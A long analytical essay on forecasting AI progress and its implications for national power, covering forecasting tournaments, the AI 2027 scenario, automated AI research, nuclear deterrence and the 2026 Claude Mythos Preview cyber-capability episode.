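In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another to change their forecasts. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier geopolitical forecasting contests. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers.

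Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on four tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension of long passages (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
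|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. On the olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent scores (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' 8.6 per cent scores 0.84. A person who knew nothing and answered 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Events with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happen, so one bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but these forecasters missed in the same direction on all four tests.

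The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical individual forecaster was less accurate than a formula that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than the typical individual, though it still did not beat the formula.

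That result reflects badly on expert judgement, but many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which a simple formula predicts well. The results also don't show whom to believe about the distant future, because the institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A harder test comes in 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

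The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to the same pool of people every few weeks or months. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy think-tank staff. In the eighth wave, published in June 2026 as Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast when AGI would arrive and how METR's time horizons would progress in the near term. For the first time, they also updated answers to a question from the first wave, held in summer 2025.

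Asking forecasters the same question repeatedly is better than running a single tournament, because a government can see how fast informed opinion is moving, and in which direction, years before anyone knows the answer. If a panel revises its forecasts in the same direction every time, its latest forecasts probably still haven't moved far enough.

### AI 2027

A scenario tells a forecast as a story, so readers can see how one event might lead to another. The most widely read is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems take over AI research inside a leading American company and become superintelligent around the end of 2027. The group assumed that each doubling of time horizons would take less time than the last, so that by 2027 AI could do software tasks that take a person years.

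Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true in full. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Nobody should expect every step to come true, so the fair way to grade a scenario is to check how fast events are moving along its path.

Graders have disagreed widely. In August 2025 the commenters on tdo's thread thought AI was falling behind the scenario. The scenario's accelerating curve had the 80 per cent time horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes 80 per cent of the time) reaching four hours by the end of that year, and GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. The best score on SWE-bench, which tests AI on fixing real software faults, was 75 per cent, while the scenario had predicted 85 per cent by then.

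By November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought AI was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed to evidence that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, several months earlier than in the scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Less than two weeks later Naam calculated that *AI 2027* overstated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of task that AI could reliably do inside OpenAI and Google.

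Mowshowitz and Naam could both be right, because one is grading the speed of research and the other the length of tasks. If so, the AI Futures Project got the pace about right but part of the mechanism wrong. Researchers would be getting a large speed-up from AI that still needs frequent human help, whereas the scenario relies on AI working alone for very long stretches. A government that followed the scenario and watched only for AI completing long tasks alone would have missed the acceleration.

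### The run of mathematical proofs in 2026

In summer 2025 the big news in AI mathematics was that models could match the world's best high-school students. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in 1992 through 2025 combined, and the most in any single year of that period was four. djbinder writes that most mathematicians were "shocked and disoriented", and sees no precedent in the history of science.

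In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 78 of the results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general statement), although some people had expected AI to be good mainly at finding these. A separate count by djbinder also gives about a fifth, slightly less than the share among recent human results.

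In August and September 2025 the institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had noticed that AI improves fastest where computers can check the answers could also have guessed that mathematics would be among the first fields in which it excelled. But nobody had a way to convert a time horizon in hours into a date when AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis. Even in October, OpenAI's model got results on only about one in eleven of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted, and few people could have predicted which ones.

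### AI as a forecaster

AI systems have also become good at forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between bots and a team of professional forecasters on questions whose answers are not yet known. Many earlier claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters relied instead on tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on those claims because information about the outcome can leak into such tests.

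In the third quarter of 2024 the professionals beat the bots by 11.3 points a question. Their lead was 8.9 points in the next quarter, 17.7 in the one after, and 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. The gap was small in the contest that Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring results* covers, which ran from January to April 2026, although extending the trend in mid-2025 would have predicted a wider one. Ben Wilson, who reported the summer results for Metaculus in December, put the lead of ten professionals over the ten best bots at 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. In September AI systems had also taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that no AI had won before.

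The superforecasters had not agreed that AI was about to overtake them. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked them when this would happen on a test called ForecastBench, and their firm, Good Judgment, objected to the institute's summary of their answers. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment denied that the superforecasters were "bullish" about AI and argued that people and AI do best together.

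Governments can now get good forecasts on many questions cheaply from bots, but it is unclear whether the bots can foresee jumps in AI. They have caught up with human forecasters, but forecasters of that kind gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning olympiad gold.

### Measures of automated AI research

If AI starts to speed up its own development, new capabilities will arrive sooner than any trend based on slower years predicts. The share of AI research done by AI is therefore one of the more useful early warnings, and so far the public learns about it mostly from the AI companies themselves.

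OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

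These figures have serious weaknesses. Anthropic used its own Claude models to help grade Claude. OpenAI counted tasks that employees chose to hand over, and employees may increasingly choose those they expect to go well. The two companies also measured different things, so the figures of 46 and 26 per cent cannot be used to rank them.

Neither figure measures the speed of research. Suppose a company has a fixed list of work and AI does 26 per cent of it instantly. The remaining 74 per cent still takes as long as before, so the company finishes about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead and does experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. It could be smaller if the AI-led work was the least important.

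METR tried to measure the speed of AI progress directly, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR mainly found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected this. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

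Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Groves's twenty-year estimate similarly escaped criticism because the figures behind it were secret. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also reported that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Peter Wildeford, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only when those models are included.

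Tom Davidson, who warned about legions of obedient AI workers, took METR's estimate as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. For that, AI progress must keep accelerating even if the supply of chips stays fixed, and Davidson breaks the loop into three links:

- Better AI must supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in models produced a lot of extra labour.
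- More labour must produce more research, even without more chips for experiments. Some economists expect progress to go only as fast as the scarcer input allows. Labour has sped up while the growth of computing has not, and progress still doubled, which counts against that view. But a shortage of chips could still bite later.
- More research must produce better AI. Here Davidson changed his mind only a little.

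He concludes that the matter "still could go either way". He adds that even without an explosion, full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster, which he does not think the world could handle.

### Averages and jumps

Forecasters have done best on broad averages, such as the doubling time of METR's time horizons or the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which Epoch AI says has been falling about 13-fold a year. They have done badly at predicting which abilities will improve unusually fast. The most dramatic case is mathematics. Another is exploiting software flaws, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend.

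Even averages become unreliable a few years out, because small differences in growth rates compound. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 10-fold. Over three years, the increases are 35-fold and roughly 1,000-fold. A defence ministry could reasonably use METR's trend line to plan next year's budget, but not a ten-year weapons programme.

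Many people foresaw rapid progress, so the answer to the first of the four questions is mostly "yes". The answer to the second is mostly "no", because forecasters misjudged the size of several jumps and hardly any of them tried to predict who would benefit. As for control, governments have at least some ways to get better information. An outside evaluator has now worked inside a leading company. In November 2026, after the acceleration had begun, Mowshowitz was still calling for the US Congress to demand the unredacted version of the evaluator's report.

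This record fits the weak form of the claim better than the strong one. Forecasters made many of their errors for ordinary reasons, such as ignoring a simple trend or lacking data that a company was keeping secret. The jump in mathematics is harder to explain this way, and better data might not have let anyone predict when it would happen. But even an accurate time horizon only measures what a model can do on a set of tasks, and a government also needs to know which country or company will become more powerful as a result.

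## From capability to national power in OpenAI's 2026 study

*AI and International Security*, a February 2026 paper by Pruet and colleagues, examines how AI capabilities might turn into national power. They found no expert who was confident of predicting the future. All four authors work for OpenAI, which would benefit if governments came to see AI computing as a source of national strength. But the paper mostly lists questions that nobody can answer yet, which makes it seem less like a sales pitch.

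The authors thank eighteen people for speaking with them, including former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, former US National Security Advisor H. R. McMaster, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre. All eighteen came from American institutions, and one was OpenAI's own chief economist. The paper doesn't list the questions asked or count how many people held each view, so it is better evidence of what worries well-placed Americans than of what experts in general believe.

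Shanahan said decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Danzig thought AI's military effect would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorbed it, and compared one that couldn't absorb it to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Pruet and colleagues consider this range of opinion unusual. Experts also disagree about lasers and hypersonic missiles, but none wonders whether those weapons will let small groups undermine states.

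### Three pathways from AI to power

Pruet and colleagues sort the possible effects of AI into three pathways and list what a government would need to know about each.

| Pathway | Main unknowns |
|---|---|
| Force and deterrence | When AI will speed up military science; how much cheaper it will make cyber, chemical and biological attacks; when it will outdo people at strategy and negotiation |
| Resources for national power | Whether computing will become a decisive resource; how much of it the most important capabilities require; how fast the cost of training and running models will fall |
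| Understanding of rivals | Whether AI can work out secrets from unprotected information; how much it will shorten decisions in a crisis; whether a state can make major discoveries inside a data centre without outsiders noticing |

On the first pathway, the paper contrasts the goal of Microsoft's chief executive, to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might slow science down. They say this could happen if AI makes such good predictions from wrong theories that researchers keep those theories for longer. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements that could settle the disagreement. AI has since solved many open problems in mathematics, but a new sensor or alloy also has to work in a laboratory.

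The second pathway could concentrate power or spread it. If the most important capabilities need far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them. If they need little computing, small groups may be able to develop dangerous weapons. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years if AGI takes a training run 2,500 times larger than any so far. Epoch AI has estimated that training runs grow four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, they would be 2,500 times larger in five or six years.

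So far, computing has not automatically led to national power. By the paper's rough estimate, the United States had more than five million AI chips, enough to produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet nobody had found a way to use that much output to change the foundations of a nation's power, either because the models were not good enough or because people had not learned to use them.

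On the third pathway, Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, until it appeared in the open literature. AI might similarly rediscover a closely guarded weapons design technique without help from a spy, or break the codes that protect other secrets. A state could do this work in a small data centre, and its rivals might find it almost impossible to detect.

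### The submarine example

The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry part of its nuclear arsenal. Submarines deter an attack because an enemy that cannot find them cannot destroy them first. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing go ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century, reaching the level planners would otherwise have expected in 2130. The last Columbia-class submarine would not yet have made its first deployment, and the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of the submarine's life, which would be about 2080 based on these figures.

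The example still works with a much smaller speed-up. From 2030, researchers would need 50 years at the normal speed to reach the level once expected for 2080. With AI, they would need five years at ten times that speed, about 17 at three times and 25 at double. Even at double speed, they would reach it in 2055, when the last submarine would still have 25 years left in service.

Superconductors offer one plausible route to better detection because they are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull causes. Navies could use them more easily if they worked at higher temperatures. AI has shown some promise in the search for such materials, though Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough.

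But some navy would still have to turn the science into a working detection system by building the sensors, spreading them across an ocean and making sense of the data. The same century of research might also produce quieter submarines or better decoys. The example is a good reason to think AI could make a weapons plan obsolete long before the weapons wear out, but a government couldn't tell from it who would gain.

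### Gradual, abrupt and uneven progress

Whether a small lead in AI matters depends on how capability grows as developers spend more. Pruet and colleagues describe two extremes and a case in between.

If progress is gradual, each increase in resources brings a modest improvement. A country slightly ahead in AI is then slightly better off, and its rivals have time to respond. A forecaster can learn a lot from ordinary measures such as the size of an economy or the number of firms using AI.

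If progress is abrupt, capability jumps once a developer passes some threshold. A lead of a few months could then be decisive, and a forecaster would need to know where the threshold is and who will cross it first. The country that is behind would also have more reason to attack before its rival crossed the threshold.

If progress is uneven, AI becomes extraordinary in a few fields and stays ordinary in others. Pruet and colleagues call this "spiky" AI and give cyber security as an example. A forecaster would then have to assess each field separately, since a country might gain a great advantage in hacking and none in moving troops.

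The record up to late 2026 looks most like uneven progress, with the largest gains on work that a computer can check. But Pruet and colleagues observe that the leading models have tended to improve at many things together, so the first group to pass one threshold might be the first to pass many. In that case, unevenness would affect the order in which a country gained powers more than it affected which country gained them.

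Smooth progress in a model can also have abrupt effects on a battlefield. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap, an attractive move that turns out badly only several decisions later. Suppose a trap can be detected only by planning at least twelve decisions ahead. A system that improves from planning eight decisions ahead to eleven will still choose the bad move. At twelve, it can avoid the trap and set traps of that depth for an opponent who cannot detect them, but a trend line for planning ability would show nothing unusual at that point.

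### Two measures of national computing

Pruet and colleagues propose two statistics that would make the second pathway easier to follow. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce output from AI models of a given quality. It would show how much AI work a country can do in ordinary times, which a count of chips alone does not. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use computing capacity for a national purpose until that capacity is running. It would show how much of the country's total capacity a government could use in an emergency.

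The two statistics can rank countries differently. Suppose country A can produce ten units of AI output a month but needs a year to redirect it from private customers, while country B can produce only three units a month but needs one month to redirect them. In a six-month crisis, A contributes nothing and B contributes 15 units, so a government that looked only at the first statistic would worry about the wrong country. A's total does not overtake B's until nearly 17 months after the decision to redirect output.

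Pruet and colleagues do not calculate either figure for any country, and doing so would be hard. Models become more efficient so quickly that a country's output at a fixed quality could rise several-fold in a year without any new chips. Statisticians would also have to decide whether a data centre that an American company runs in another country counts as American. Both figures measure supply, so a country could score well on each even if its army were unable to use the AI available to it.

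### If institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, gives a fuller version of Danzig's view of adoption and reaches a much calmer forecast. It separates four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations slowly change their work and rules to suit. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform economies and societies over decades, even if capabilities improve quickly.

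They offered evidence in a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Almost a year after ChatGPT users got access to "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent used one on any given day. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan noted that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. People use AI more now, but these figures show how far use can lag behind access.

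The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has found the same pattern in history. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, summarised on his website, covers Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, its loss of the lead to the United States and Germany in the second, and Japan's later challenge to the United States. Ding told Wang (2025), in the interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leaders were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the inventions. He stresses education systems that give many people basic engineering skills.

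*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the idea to armed forces, using electricity as its case. Inventors produced the electric dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884. Militaries came to use electricity for wireless telegraphy, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns. Electricity played a notable role in the First World War, and militaries used it more widely and deeply between the wars. It also made factories more productive, so countries could make more weapons of every kind. The productivity gains came slowly, because a factory that only swapped its steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came only after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

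Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but being first did not help Russia much. The country did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930, and Ding and Dafoe argue that this weak industrial base kept it from taking full advantage of electricity. To check whether Russia was simply bad at adopting new weapons, they also compare how Russia and Britain adopted submarines, a narrower technology.

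If Ding is right, a government can forecast power shifts fairly well, provided it counts engineers and tracks how firms use AI instead of following model scores. He concluded in 2023, based on how well innovations spread in China, that the country was far from being a science and technology superpower. Early in 2026 he told the South China Morning Post that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would decide the technological contest between the United States and China.

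Despite the rapid progress of 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they write that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But when they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results.

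In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish argues that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China will speed up adoption by clearing many of the obstacles. But firms and armies competed fiercely in the age of electricity too, and electrification still took decades. A better reason to doubt that adoption will be slow is that AI may do part of the work of fitting itself into an organisation, whereas electric motors could not help engineers redesign a factory. AI companies have already adopted it fast enough to speed up their own research. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that many obstacles lie in laws and slow institutions rather than in the technology, though they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

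The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also acknowledges a large exception, which is that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt AI. Someone who uses AI to break into a power grid needs a capable model and a target, but does not need a new training programme or a change in the law. Slow adoption therefore gives governments time to see power shift between states, but much less time to see it shift from states to small groups.

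A slow change can still be hard to predict. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote an earlier forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor found its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. They say that even under their own view, AI's social effects three to five years ahead are "anyone's guess". They still expect governments to have time to react, and want governments to use that time to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

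### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country that adopted AI quickly might not be able to do much with its new strength against a nuclear-armed rival. He makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and means it to cover superintelligence as well as weaker systems.

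Until nuclear weapons existed, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A country with nuclear weapons can skip that step, so even a weak one is dangerous to invade. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To remove this protection, AI would have to give its owner either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them.

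Fearon thinks neither is likely. To succeed in a first strike, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. Suppose a country has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent, and on average two survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one.

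A country that feared such a strike would also respond, even without advanced AI of its own. Fearon lists several options:

- It could build large numbers of decoys, which are cheap and make the search much harder.
- It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with printed tables of random codes.
- It could move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.
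- It could get around missile defences by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon points out that drug smugglers succeed despite great efforts to stop them.

Fearon also rejects the assumption that superintelligence could do anything physics allows, because a government cannot plan against every imaginable threat. Some limits are fairly clear. If a general chooses a line of attack by flipping a coin in private, even a superintelligence could not work out the choice before the order goes out. Fearon makes one exception, for AI that could control the minds of leaders and officers, and admits to having no good answer to that.

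The 13 per cent figure depends on each weapon surviving or failing independently. A breakthrough in undersea sensing could expose every submarine in the open ocean at once, and a single flaw in a command system could disable many weapons together. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could put an opponent's ability to retaliate at risk. Two other specialists, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, consider the question unsettled. They told Rodriguez in an interview for 80,000 Hours that if AI did undermine deterrence, a state could gain unrivalled power to threaten others.

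Countermeasures also take time, and a government has to know that it needs them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches it. Fearon accepts that delays could matter and that a race to restore deterrence would itself be dangerous. He also allows that superiority in cyber operations could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, shares Mitre's worry that leaders may act on capabilities that a rival only seems to have.

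Ding's account of slow adoption makes both sides of this dispute less certain. A navy would need years to fill an ocean with new sensors, but its rival would also need years to redesign the forces those sensors threatened. The danger is greatest if the attacker finishes first, which might happen if its project were mostly software. Fearon is probably right that a rapid, reliable disarming strike is unlikely, but his case is weaker for the years just after a breakthrough, before the other side has adjusted.

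Nuclear deterrence also offers only limited protection. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AI to help armies take territory from countries without them. A nuclear-armed country that fell far behind in AI might keep its borders but still lose markets, allies and influence. North Korea, for example, is hard to invade but doesn't often get what it wants from other countries. Fearon expects the main danger to come from individuals and small groups, who could use AI to make biological or chemical weapons or to spread distrust. That would also shift power, and nuclear weapons would do little to prevent it.

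### What governments could know in 2026

By early 2026, current and former senior American officials saw that a shift of power might be coming, but they could not tell how large it would be or who would gain from it. Most of the unknowns that Pruet and colleagues list can be studied. Governments could measure how much AI speeds up a branch of science, or how much computing power each country has. This favours the weak form of the claim. But such research would not show how a rival would respond, and Fearon's argument depends heavily on that response.

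Pruet and colleagues offer less on control. Their two statistics would help a government notice a shift but not stop one, and they found no coherent programme for the wider research they think necessary. They warn that uncertainty may have created "a period of false stability", in which governments put off expensive preparations because experts disagree. They think much of the debate about when far more capable AI will arrive is now between two years and ten, and that international security institutions change too slowly for either, while the last Columbia-class submarine is due to go to sea after even the later date.

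## Claude Mythos Preview and the governments' response in April 2026

Pruet and colleagues had given cyber security as an example of a field where AI might become extraordinary while staying ordinary elsewhere. On 7 April 2026, two months after their paper, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

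Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix such flaws before attackers could use them to break in. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company also offered up to $100 million of free use.

### Who knew before the announcement

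Specialists had good reason to expect a model like Claude Mythos Preview. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models already had sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. That same week, OpenAI released the first model it rated "high capability" for cyber security.

The public learned of Mythos by accident on 26 March, when *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement where anyone could find it. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year.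 Fortune (2026) reported that these warnings began at least a month before 10 April.

Some officials acted on them. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of the leading AI companies about the security of their models and how to respond to attacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

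But not every agency that knew about the model had access to it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps American banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves. Anthropic had briefed CISA, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agency still had no access two weeks after the announcement. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, though Axios could not establish whether this was why it lacked access. The National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, was using Mythos even though the department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was fighting the company in court.

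### Finance ministries and central banks

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) made the meeting public three days later, and the news alarmed officials abroad. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders that Friday. The Bank of England arranged an emergency briefing for the heads of Britain's eight largest banks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*, and the European Central Bank called in euro-area banks.

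The following week, finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They had expected to discuss the war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt. According to a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times as *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, Mythos dominated the discussions instead. Bloomberg's reporters, in an article published in The Star as *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite*, wrote that the war still dominated and that Mythos "added a layer of dread". In both accounts, Mythos was one of the officials' main worries, though few of them had heard of it two weeks earlier.

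Officials had little information about Mythos, and most could not tell whether it posed much greater risks than those they had been warning about for years. Canada's finance minister called it an "unknown unknown". They also had no obvious forum for dealing with it. The Financial Stability Board, which normally coordinates on threats to the financial system, has mostly stayed out of cyber security because some members do not want to share their weaknesses with a group that includes China. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said she did not think a suitable governance framework existed.

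Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked when regulators should write rules for such a technology, a question very close to Collingridge's dilemma. He said that regulators who move too early may miss the target or distort the technology's development, but that if they move too late, "things can get out of control".

### The British tests

Britain could check Anthropic's claims itself because its AI Security Institute, a government body, had been testing the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. The institute published its results for Mythos six days after the announcement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73 per cent of expert-level security exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

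The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, Mythos's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The network had no active defenders and the test had no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system.

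In May the institute tested a newer version. It finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Glasswing partners had been using this newer version since 7 April, so for the first month the best public evidence from any government understated the capabilities of the model that a few dozen organisations already had.

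### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws. The estimate takes several steps:

1. Epoch AI collected scores from about fifteen tests of cyber ability, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw.
2. It adjusted tests on which a perfect score was impossible. One contains 898 flaws, but its makers thought that only 60 to 70 per cent of them could be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch AI counted 65 per cent, or about 584 flaws, as full marks.
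3. It combined the scores into one index. Indexes of this kind estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests.
4. It plotted the index against each model's date and drew a straight line through the results since early 2025.
5. It measured how far Mythos stood above the line and converted the distance into time. If the line rises by two points a month, for example, a model 14 points above it is seven months ahead.

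The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months. A government that had planned by the trend would have expected a model this good in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 allowing for the uncertainty. That error is small compared with the CIA's error of nearly four years in predicting the Soviet bomb.

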